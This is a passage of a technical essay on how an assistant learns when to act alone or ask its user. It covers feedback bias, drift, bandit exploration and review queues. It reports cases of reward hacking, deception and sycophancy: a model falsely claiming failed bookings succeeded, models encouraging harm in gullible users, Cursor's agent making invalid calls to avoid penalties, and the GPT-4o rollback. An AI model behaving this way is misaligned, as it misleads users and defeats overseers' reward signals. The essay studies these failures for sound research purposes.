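None of these field studies shows the same person judging the same action at different times. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, proposes a system that learns which actions a supervisor will approve and gradually forgets old answers. Ou reports that no public dataset follows an individual supervisor's decisions as their tolerance changes. The closest one Ou identifies, R-Judge, contains records of agents' actions that people labeled safe or unsafe once. Ou therefore tests the system on a simulated supervisor, much as Son and colleagues simulated drift by switching reward models. A simulation can test whether a method follows a given drift, but someone has to choose how fast the simulated preferences change.

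A useful study would keep the agent unchanged and show the same people the same proposed actions every month, mixed in with their normal requests. It would repeat some actions within a few days to distinguish lasting change from the kind of inconsistency Keswani and colleagues found in their kidney-allocation study. To separate the agent's influence from other causes, researchers would also have to randomly assign some users to an agent that asks more often.

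Slow drift is hard to detect in one person. Suppose a user objects to 20% of a set of cases and becomes more tolerant by 0.19 a month. A researcher would need about 1,400 independent answers in each of two consecutive months for the change between them to be twice its standard error. Over five months, the change would be about five times as large, so about 80 answers at the start and 80 at the end would be enough. A group average needs far fewer answers per person, but a learner can't use it to work out how fast any one of its users is changing.

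## Do errors in human feedback average out?

The tracking bounds above assume that errors in feedback cancel in the long run. Some do, such as occasional clicks on the wrong button. But moods give neighboring labels the same error, and a tired user may approve everything. Moods cause a fairly small bias that an engineer can often reduce. Reflexive approvals cause a bias that doesn't depend on the step size.

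### Moods and curved scores

In the scalar model, moods make the estimate fluctuate more but don't shift its long-run average. Each correction is proportional to the gap, so overshoots and undershoots cancel. The score learner behaves differently because its score is a curved function of its weights.

Suppose the learner has a single weight θ, its score is σ(θ), and the user objects to 20% of cases. The right weight is then −1.39. With a step size of 0.1, the learner closes about 1.6% of a small gap per label, like the best tracker in the scalar model. A weight that is 0.5 too high gives a score of 29%, which is 9 percentage points too high, while a weight that is 0.5 too low gives a score of 13%, which is 7 points too low. The learner therefore corrects the first error faster, and the weight spends more time below its target than above it.

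To a first approximation, the long-run average of the weight is off by

−a · τ · (1 − 2p)/4

where a is the step size, p is the objection rate, and τ measures correlation as before. With independent labels, τ is 1 and the bias is −0.015. If neighboring labels have a correlation of 0.8, τ is 9 and the bias is about −0.135. Correlation and curvature multiply because correlation increases the variance of the weight ninefold, and the curve turns a fixed share of that variance into bias. A straight line would turn none of it into bias.

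Huo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Collusion of Memory and Nonlinearity in Stochastic Approximation With Constant Stepsize*, prove the general version for data that the learner doesn't influence. Apart from smaller terms, the long-run bias is

α · (b_m + b_n + b_c)

where α is the step size. The term b_n comes from curvature alone, and b_c from curvature combined with correlation. In the example, they contribute 0.015 and 0.12 of the bias. The term b_m comes from correlation alone and can appear even in a linear update, if the strength of the pull varies with the data. This could happen if the assistant refers more cases in the same weeks when the user objects more. The theorem covers logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which is close to the score learner.

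### Removing the bias with two step sizes

Averaging the weights over time doesn't remove the error. *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Allmeier and Gast, 2024) shows that the average differs from the right value by αV plus an error of order α², where V is a constant. In the example, the averaged weight settles near −1.52, which gives a score of 18% instead of 20%. Averaging the scores instead would give 20%, because the corrections balance only when the average score equals the objection rate. With several weights, though, the overall average score can be correct while scores for particular kinds of cases are wrong.

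The remedy in both papers is Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. The engineer runs two learners on the same labels, one with step α and one with step 2α, and averages each over time. The second average has twice the bias, so

2 · average(α) − average(2α)

cancels the leading term. With steps of 0.1 and 0.2, the biases are about −0.135 and −0.27, and the combination removes nearly all of both.

With correlated labels, the random error of the averaged weight is about 7.5/√n after n labels, so it exceeds the bias until n reaches about 3,000. In a simulation by Allmeier and Gast, some averages were still noisy after 100,000 steps.

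Extrapolation also requires the bias to be proportional to the step size α. Allmeier and Gast prove that it is for systems that respond smoothly to the learner's estimates. They allow those estimates to influence the data, as Lamouri and colleagues do for two loops. Without smoothness, Allmeier and Gast point out, the bias is generally of order √α. Extrapolation would then leave about 59% of the bias (2 − √2 ≈ 0.59). The assistant's cut-off could cause this problem if many cases had nearly identical scores.

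Hadavi and colleagues relax the smoothness condition, requiring it only at the solution, and allow updates that clip values or accept and reject proposals. The bias is still at most of order α, the step size. But this upper bound doesn't establish that doubling the step size doubles the bias, so it doesn't by itself justify extrapolation.

### Extrapolation when the user changes

These theorems assume a fixed target. If the target drifts, a tracker's lag is inversely proportional to its step size, so a learner with step 2α has half the lag of one with step α. Extrapolation removes an error that grows with the step size, but in the scalar model it also raises the lag from L to 2L − L/2, or 1.5L. With α = 0.016 and v = 0.001, the lag rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

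In the scalar model, extrapolating from the two current estimates, without averaging over time, gives the same lag and noise as a single tracker whose step is two thirds of α. An engineer could restore the original lag by making both steps 50% larger.

The averaging causes more trouble, because at this rate of drift an average over 3,000 labels lags another 1.5 behind the estimates it combines, and extrapolation does not change that extra lag. Without averaging, the bias hardly matters. With a step of 0.1 and correlated labels, the weight typically fluctuates by about 0.67, so removing a bias of 0.135 would reduce the typical error only from 0.68 to 0.67. For an assistant that has to follow a changing user, the extra fluctuation caused by moods is a much bigger problem than the bias.

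### Errors that always point the same way

Now suppose that each correction contains an average error b:

x(t+1) = x(t) + η · (κ · (target − x(t)) + b + noise(t))

Here κ is the contraction rate, the strength of the pull toward the target. The correction averages zero when x equals the target plus b/κ, so the learner converges to that point or tracks it. The step size η scales the whole bracket, so it doesn't change where the bracket is zero. A weaker pull makes the shift larger. With κ = 0.1, an error of 0.02 in each correction moves the resting point by 0.2.

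In the single-weight example, suppose the user approves a quarter of the cases they would have objected to if they had looked more carefully. The objection rate falls from 20% to 15%, so b is −0.05. Near the right weight, κ is 0.16, which predicts that the weight will shift by −0.31. The actual shift is −0.35 because the curve flattens at lower scores. With independent labels, this bias exceeds the random error of the averaged weight after about 50 labels. With more labels, the averaged weight varies less but stays centered on the wrong value.

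| Change | Variance from noise | Bias from moods | Lag behind a drifting user | Systematic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the step size | Halved | Halved | Doubled | Unchanged |
| Average over a long period | Nearly removed | Unchanged | Grows with the period | Unchanged |
| Extrapolate from two current estimates | A third lower | Mostly removed | 1.5 times as large | Unchanged |

Running the loops at different speeds doesn't help either. The fast loop settles on a value that fits the biased labels, and the slow loop then responds to that value.

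The shift can be large in practice. Anthropic's tired testers blocked dangerous commands less than a third as often as its fresh testers did. If fatigue reduced all objections in the same proportion, a tired user would object only 20% of the time in a case where a fresh user would object 68% of the time. An assistant that learned from tired users, and acted alone whenever the chance of an objection was below 20%, would then act alone in every case where fresh users would object less than 68% of the time.

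### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of biased feedback in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

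OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the scalar model, a signal with bias b that makes up a fifth of the total reward moves the resting point by a fifth of b/κ if the other signals are unbiased. A useful signal can therefore make the system worse if its weight is too large. Thumbs ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they sometimes favor agreeable answers, and collecting more of them doesn't remove that bias.

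The OpenAI case is limited evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

It is clearer why the checks failed. Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version and compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, with good results. But these measures share much of the bias of the new reward signal, so a version that had learned to please users would do well on them. A larger test would have produced the same result with a smaller margin of error. The offline evaluations also looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it.

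### Training a model on approval

Several months before the rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this problem under controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts and covered therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky actions, and politics.

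Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model had already been safety-trained. In the booking task, the booking tool failed without the user being able to see it. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the therapy chats, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

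The most important result for the theory comes from a mixed population of therapy users. The researchers made as few as 2% of them "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, and gave these users background details suggesting they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved normally with everyone else. A learner with one weight for all users would have moved by only about 2% of the gameable users' bias. A language model can learn a different response for each kind of user, so the bias fully affects how it treats the gameable users but barely changes its average behavior across all users.

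Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. One would expect this if the filter removed only the errors it could detect and training still rewarded the rest.

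These experiments show what biased feedback can do, but they don't measure how common it is. The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses and describe their setup for advice on risky actions as unrealistic. The model they used is also far less capable than current ones. But there is evidence of agreeable behavior in real products. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how sycophancy arises in training, cites research on interpersonal advice in which AI systems validated people's actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

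### Rewards that went wrong at Cursor

Cursor's experience shows that a reward can be biased even when users react honestly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from real use into rewards, updates the model, tests it, and can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

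Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. Cursor had discarded examples with invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

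Under the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues give for Cursor's suggestion tool, a suggestion with a 10% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. This is intended, because bad suggestions distract the programmer. But the same reward would encourage an agent to avoid making code changes that someone has asked for.

Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. It noticed the second through monitoring and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to get away with than a simulated benchmark does, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is convincing for failures that annoy users or change a metric that someone monitors, such as the rate of edits. It is much less convincing for sycophancy, because the users who tried the new GPT-4o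 before its release liked it and so had nothing to report.

### Audits, later ratings and separate tests

One possible correction is to have someone carefully review a small random sample of cases, measure how far off the ordinary labels are, and subtract the difference. If the user wrongly approves 5% of all cases, reviewing about 120 cases would measure that rate with a typical error of 2 percentage points. In the single-weight example, this would reduce the error from 0.35 to roughly 0.13. Halving the remaining error would take four times as many reviews.

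The calculation assumes that the careful answer is right. If the reviewer overlooks a fifth of the mistakes, a fifth of the bias remains. The calculation also assumes that one correction fits all cases. Feedback from a user who gets tired needs a larger correction at the end of a session than at the beginning, and ten kinds of cases with different biases need ten samples. Rare problems are even harder to detect. If a model manipulates only 2% of users, an auditor needs about 150 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one manipulated user. The sample must also include cases that the assistant handled alone.

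Meta does something similar on a much larger scale for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) reports that the main reward comes from trained annotators who compare answers, because Meta can control the quality of their judgments. Meta also tested five signals from ordinary users and kept two, whether the user continues the conversation within ten minutes and whether they react with a thumbs-up. It uses these only to select training examples. The team filters the annotators' comparisons by differences in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't learn to prefer answers for such superficial reasons.

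In week-long tests with real users, seven of the eight models Meta released after launch increased engagement. But the annotators also rank answers by how engaging they are. The method can correct for noisy ratings and superficial preferences, but not for any difference between what keeps people chatting and what they would want on reflection.

Later ratings address a different source of error. A user who has just heard that a flight is booked may be satisfied, but won't be after discovering a problem with the booking at the airport. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor also uses delayed feedback by measuring whether an edit stays in the codebase, which assumes that programmers eventually find and remove bad code. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks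 to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Waiting for later ratings makes the labels older. If the user drifts by 0.001 per case and handles 100 cases a day, a one-week delay adds 0.7 to the lag, twice the bias of 0.35 in the example. At the rate of 0.0065 a day, estimated above from the rise in automatic approval, the same delay adds only 0.05 and would be well worth it. Later ratings also depend on the consequences becoming visible and on the system not having changed the user's standards in the meantime. For example, a user may still be grateful a month after a chatbot talked them into a bad decision.

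Separate tests don't rely on users' reactions. CursorBench, Cursor's own set of coding tests, includes a task in which the user blames the wrong part of a program, to see whether the model challenges the mistake (Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*). A model can't pass this task by agreeing with the user. But someone has to decide in advance when agreement is wrong, so one method described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* labels each of the user's claims by whether it is valid, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

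Such tests find only the failures that someone thought to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, but had no release test for it until after the rollback. Even a test for the right problem can miss it. The manipulative models of Williams and colleagues often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better. A test that does catch the problem can block a release, but unless engineers also change the reward or the labels, the next round of training pulls the model toward the same wrong target.

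## Does feedback still arrive from cases the system decides alone?

Suppose the user has approved hundreds of invoices from regular suppliers. These invoices now score about 0.02, below the cut-off of 0.20, so the inbox assistant pays them without asking. Then a colleague falls for a forged invoice, and the user becomes much stricter. If the assistant asked about a regular supplier's invoice now, the user would object half the time.

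If the exploration rate is zero, the assistant doesn't ask, so neither the score learner nor the threshold bandit gets a label that could reveal the change.

Selective feedback also makes it harder to detect when a user becomes stricter than when they relax. If the user relaxes about something the assistant still refers to them, they approve those cases and the score falls. But the assistant gets no label when the user becomes stricter about something it handles alone. An assistant that never explores will therefore tend to handle more and more cases alone, even if the user's standards tighten as often as they loosen.

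Some decisions reveal the true outcome whatever the person chooses. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies people in this situation who are learning when to trust an AI's prediction. For example, a doctor who starts antibiotics before the lab results arrive still gets the results. After each case, these learners can work out how every possible threshold would have performed, so they don't need to explore.

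More labels from referred cases don't solve the assistant's problem. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proves a similar point about companies that release changes to AI systems based on offline tests, without a trial on users. Under the paper's assumptions, a company can estimate how test results relate to real outcomes from the trials it does run. But applying that estimate to changes that skip the trial is an extrapolation that the available data can't refute. The paper proposes running a trial on a random fraction of the changes that would otherwise skip it. Kiyani and colleagues include random referrals in SOS for the same reason.

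### What a changing world costs a bandit

In the standard bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine they played. Dynamic regret is the expected total payout from playing the best machine at every moment, minus the gambler's expected total. Ordinary regret uses an easier comparison, the best single machine for the whole period. If acting alone is right for the first half of a year and asking is right for the second, an assistant that always acts alone may have no ordinary regret despite being wrong for six months.

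Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, measure change by a variation budget V. At each step they take the largest change in any machine's expected payout, and V limits the sum of these changes over T steps. They prove that the best achievable worst-case dynamic regret is of order

(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

apart from a factor that is logarithmic in K. With two options, 10,000 cases, a drift of 0.001 per case and constants of 1, this is about 1,260, or 0.13 per case on a scale where payouts lie between 0 and 1.

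The proof of the lower bound resembles Khodadadian's, but here a new best machine is chosen at random at the start of each block. If that machine pays ε more than the others, the gambler needs about K/ε² plays to identify it. When blocks are about that long, the best machine changes just as the gambler is identifying it. In the example, the hardest case has blocks of about 126 plays and an ε of about 0.13.

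The regret per case grows with the cube root of the drift, as does the typical error of a well-tuned tracker. Seeing only the chosen option's payout therefore doesn't change how regret depends on drift, provided the learner keeps exploring. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, reach the same rate in V and T by using only recent data and choosing the option with the highest plausible payout. When V is unknown, their bound has an extra term of order T^(3/4). With the same numbers, but leaving out K, this term raises the bound from 1,000 to 2,000. Like Khodadadian's tracking bounds, their bounds don't cover drift that the assistant causes.

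The assistant's problem is harder than the gambler's in one respect, because a gambler always sees some payout but an assistant that acts alone may get no feedback.

### Low regret in a stable world

Garivier and Moulines proved in 2008 that a learner with very low regret in a stable world must do badly after some change. In a stable world, the best methods' regret grows only with log T, where T is the number of cases, because they try inferior options more and more rarely. Suppose such a method tries an inferior option an average of nine times in 10,000 cases, roughly the logarithm of 10,000. In at least one of the nine equal stretches of about 1,100 cases, it tries that option no more than once on average. If the option becomes the best one for that stretch, the method will probably try it too rarely to detect the change and will make the wrong choice about 1,100 times.

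In general, N tries leave gaps of about T/N cases between them. The loss from exploring in a stable world, multiplied by the loss from missing the worst change, is therefore at least of order T. The two losses are equal at about √T, which here means 100 tries and gaps of 100 cases. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021) report in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* that nearly all methods for changing bandits force about √T tries of every option, and that these tries account for most of the methods' regret.

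### The price of exploration

Suppose supplier invoices make up a tenth of the cases that the assistant settles alone. The user would now object to half of them, so a fraction p = 0.05 of settled cases would draw an objection. At an exploration rate of μ, n settled cases cost the user μn referrals. Each settled case has a probability of μp of being referred and drawing an objection, so the first objection arrives after an average of

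1/(μp)

cases. With μ = 0.01, that is 2,000 cases. If the assistant settles 90 cases a day, the average wait is 22 days, and there is a 5% chance that it exceeds two months.

During that time, the assistant pays an average of 99 invoices that the user would have stopped. This number depends only on μ, the 1% chance that the assistant asks about any such invoice. If the user objects less often, the wait is longer, but the unwanted payments are also further apart.

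The last column of the table combines the penalties, counting an unwanted action as 1 and an interruption as 0.2. Paying a supplier invoice without asking has an expected penalty of 0.5, compared with 0.2 for asking first. The calculation includes the exploration done over 10,000 settled cases and one change, and assumes that the assistant asks about every supplier invoice after the first objection.

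| Exploration rate | Referrals per 10,000 settled cases | Average wait for an objection, in cases | Unwanted payments before it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 20,000 | 999 | 602 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2,000 | 99 | 80 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 1,000 | 49 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 200 | 9 | 206 |

The best rate is about 0.017. If one such change occurs over a longer period T, the best rate falls and the lowest total loss grows with √T, which matches the tradeoff Garivier and Moulines found.

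The calculation is optimistic because a single objection is weak evidence. Suppose 1% of settled cases would have drawn an objection even before the change. An alarm set to go off at four or more objections in 100 random referrals would have about a 2% chance of going off if the rate were still 1%, and about a 74% chance if it had risen to 5%. But at μ = 0.01, it takes nearly four months to collect 100 random referrals from one user.

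If the user notices and reports one unwanted payment in ten, the average number of such payments before the assistant learns of the problem falls from 99 to about 9. Complaints work best for conspicuous mistakes. The user may never complain about a subscription that renews at a slightly higher price, even if they would have rejected the renewal when asked.

Random referrals are useful for learning, but preventing errors with them alone takes a lot of human checking. In the random-auditing baseline of *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a person must check about 95% of the AI's decisions to reach a 5% error rate.

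### Asking only when the system is unsure

The assistant might avoid most of these referrals by asking only about uncertain cases. Ou tests this idea with an approval gateway for AI agents that use tools. The gateway estimates the supervisor's tolerance for each action with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model as CARE's rectifier, so one answer also affects its estimates for similar actions. It allows actions whose estimated chance of approval is above an upper threshold, blocks those below a lower one, and asks the supervisor about the rest.

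Ou simulated 1,500 decisions by a supervisor whose trust grew gradually and then abruptly reset at decision 750. In the phase that included the reset, the gateway decided 68% of cases alone and got 97.3% of those right. A version that learned about each tool separately was right only 69% of the time. Over the last 940 decisions, the gateway asked 508 questions, compared with 940 for a system that always asks. Ou's referral rates for the two phases of this period, 32% and 36%, imply only about 315 questions, so the exact saving is unclear. Ou also tuned the thresholds on the phase that included the reset, which a deployed system couldn't do before a change happened.

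The gateway was no better than random selection at choosing which questions to learn from. With the same number of questions, its decisions were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% when it asked about random cases. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but random questions also did better in a second test. The figures there were 75.8% and 76.2% with a reset, and 80.6% and 83.9% without one, so drift wasn't the main cause. Ou's explanation is that once the gateway becomes confident about a group of actions, it stops asking about them and never updates its estimate, so it can't correct an estimate that was wrong from the start or detect later changes in the supervisor's view.

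### Why forgetting doesn't create new questions

Forgetting old data is essential for tracking, but it may not prompt the assistant to ask for new feedback. Suppose the assistant has 200 old labels for supplier invoices, four of which are objections, so it estimates the objection rate at 2%. If it halves the weight of all 200 labels, the estimate is still 2%, and the assistant still doesn't ask. A learner with a constant step size doesn't even reduce the weights while it isn't asking, because its old labels lose weight only when new ones arrive.

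Forgetting reduces the evidence behind an estimate, but it leads to new questions only if the referral rule responds to that loss, for example by asking whenever too little evidence remains. In a Gaussian process with time decay, the estimate also returns to its starting value as the evidence fades, and Ou's gateway asks a question at that value. The gateway should therefore eventually ask about a neglected action again, but in the simulation this apparently happened too slowly to help. Ou suggests choosing questions by how much information they are likely to provide, with older information counting for less.

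Forced exploration is unnecessary if all options change together. Komiyama and colleagues prove this for a method that keeps a growing window of past results and discards the older part whenever two parts differ by more than chance would explain. Its regret grows with log T when nothing changes, and with about √T when abrupt changes affect all options together. This is consistent with the result of Garivier and Moulines, whose worst case is a change that affects only an option the learner neglects.

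A general change in the user's tolerance is of the first kind. Suppose the user objects to 40% of referred cases and then becomes stricter by 0.5 about everything, which raises the rate to 52%. With about 130 labels from before the change and 130 from after it, the difference would be twice its standard error. At 100 labels per 1,000 cases, the assistant could detect the change after about 1,300 cases without any random referrals. It could then correct the scores of supplier invoices along with all the others. The reset in Ou's simulation was largely of this kind, which may be why the gateway recovered from it so well. But if the user has become stricter only about supplier invoices, the assistant can't detect that from answers about meetings.

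### Meta's moderation bandit

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta has used a bandit with both forgetting and exploration to decide which posts its human moderators should review. In December 2021, about 15,000 reviewers checked over 2 million pieces of content a day. Many risk models flag possible violations, such as hate speech or nudity, but their scores aren't comparable. Each model's reliability also changes as people find new ways to evade it.

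The bandit rescales each model's score to predict the severity of a violation, then uses the highest prediction. Only a reviewer can establish the true severity, so the bandit adds a margin of uncertainty to each prediction to get labels for neglected posts. For each range of a model's scores, the margin is proportional to

1/√(discounted sum of squared scores)

The sum covers reviewed posts in that range, and older posts count for less. If no new labels arrive, the sum shrinks and the margin grows. For example, if a label lost half its weight every day, four days without labels would make the margin four times as large. The posts then move up the queue until reviewers check some of them, so giving old labels less weight can lead to new reviews. The system updates its estimates every five minutes.

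However large the margin is, it can't help with a post that every model scores at zero, because the bandit multiplies each risk score by a learned factor and the result is still zero. When a wave of racist comments used emojis that were harmless in other contexts, Meta built a new risk model to detect those emojis in discussions of football. The bandit could then learn how reliable the new model was. User reports are another way to find such posts. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which summarizes Meta's published methods, lists them among the events that can send content to review.

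In August 2021, Meta compared the bandit with its previous ranking system in a test with about 2.1 million reviews. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit increased the total value of the reviewed content by 13% (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 25.2%). The value of a violating post depends on its severity and expected future views. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old system would have needed about 780,000 extra hours of review a year to match this increase.

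The test does not show how much of the gain came from exploration, because the bandit also combined more specialized models and updated much more often. During the test, Meta removed the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets because of world events, so the result may leave out some of the fastest changes. Meta chose the discount and the margin size in a simulator based on the previous 30 days of data. If the simulator's labels came only from posts Meta had already chosen to review, it had little information about the posts Meta had not chosen.

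### When people can't answer every question

With a fixed number of reviewers, every exploratory review takes the place of another review. Wang and Rachev (2026) model this as a queue in *Operating Imperfect AI*. They assume that each task's risk score, the length of the queue, and whether the AI is currently reliable or has drifted are all known. The system should refer a task to a reviewer if the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the direct cost of a review plus the loss from making every later task wait longer. The best risk-score threshold for referral therefore rises when the queue is long and falls when the AI becomes less reliable.

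These two adjustments conflict when the AI drifts, because more tasks then need review and the queue grows. Suppose the inbox user can answer an average of 20 questions a day, and questions arrive at random times. If an average of 15 arrive each day, about 3 are open on average. At 19 a day, about 19 are open, and at 20 or more the backlog grows without limit. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of workload and drift, no policy can maintain the safety standard and also keep the queue from growing forever.

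Their model assumes the controller can detect when the AI has become unreliable. Selective feedback undermines this assumption, because the AI may be failing on tasks that nobody reviews. A rule based only on current risk scores also drops exploratory referrals first when reviewers are busy, because those cases look the safest. The system then stops checking for hidden changes just when cases showing other signs of drift are filling the review queue.

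One solution is to reserve part of the reviewers' time for exploration. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a bandit only B labels over T rounds. The best achievable dynamic regret, apart from logarithmic factors, is then of order

(K · V)^(1/3) · T / B^(1/3)

If every round has a label, B equals T and this is the rate of Besbes and colleagues. With an eighth of the labels, the regret doubles. In the running example, 1,000 cases produce 109 labels, so the regret is about 2.1 times as high as with full feedback. The best tracker's typical error increases by the same proportion.

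The timing of labels also matters, because a change can go unnoticed during a long gap between them. Li and Li's method runs several learners over shorter and longer periods, and each starts with its own batch of labels. It guarantees these learners labels at about half the average rate the label budget allows, and releases more when label use falls behind an even pace. For an assistant with ten exploratory questions a month, even pacing would mean asking one about every three days instead of using all ten in the first week.

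*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests a more reactive schedule for a system that switches between prediction methods. The system reserves some labels for regular checks and requests a short burst of up to five per batch after a surprising result. It also tries out a switch before making it permanent. With at most 100 labels and audits that favored certain examples, its rate of recovery within ten batches of a recurring change was between 0.64 and 0.80. For gradual changes, raising the limit to 160 labels brought the recovery rate to 0.94.

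Because the audits favor some examples, the system uses importance weighting, as SOS does. One comparison method capped the weights at 4, which prevents a single rare label from dominating the estimate. But an example that the method checks at a tenth of the average rate should have a weight of 10, so the cap leaves some of the bias.

### When exploration itself could do harm

The inbox assistant explores by asking a question that seems unnecessary, so a random choice takes some of the user's attention but doesn't cause a dangerous action. Other systems can learn the outcome only by acting. A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, so exploring at random would mean lending to people it expects to default. The assistant would also have to act first if it tried to learn from consequences that the user can't judge in advance, such as whether a client takes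 offense at a declined invitation.

*MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses a human expert to make such exploration safer. For each case, the system selects the action with the highest plausible reward, then calculates the gap between the highest and lowest plausible rewards for that action. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the expert chooses the action instead. Otherwise the system acts alone and learns from the result.

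The expert can make mistakes too. In the model of Su and colleagues, the chance that the expert picks an action rises with its expected reward, at a rate set by a rationality parameter. With a parameter of 5 and two actions with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, the expert picks the better one 82% of the time. In some settings, the system receives data only on which action the expert chose. For example, once a doctor takes over a treatment decision, the system may never receive data on how the patient did.

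The system asks the expert for help less often as it gains confidence. This is desirable if the expected rewards stay fixed, as Su and colleagues assume, but if they drift, the system could remain confident in outdated estimates. When it acts alone, it still observes the result of its action, so it can detect when that action becomes worse, but not when an action it has stopped choosing becomes better. Discounting old data, as Meta does, would make the system less confident again, so it would go back to asking the expert.

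An engineer can also restrict exploration according to how harmful an error would be. For payments and other actions that are hard to reverse, the assistant should explore only by asking the user at random about cases it would otherwise decide alone, and wait for the answer before it acts. For invitations that the user can still accept later, the assistant could decline immediately and show the user a random 1% of these decisions in the evening. This takes as much of the user's attention as asking in advance but causes no delay. The engineer would have to keep labels from these reviews separate from answers given in advance, because people may judge a finished action differently from a proposed one.
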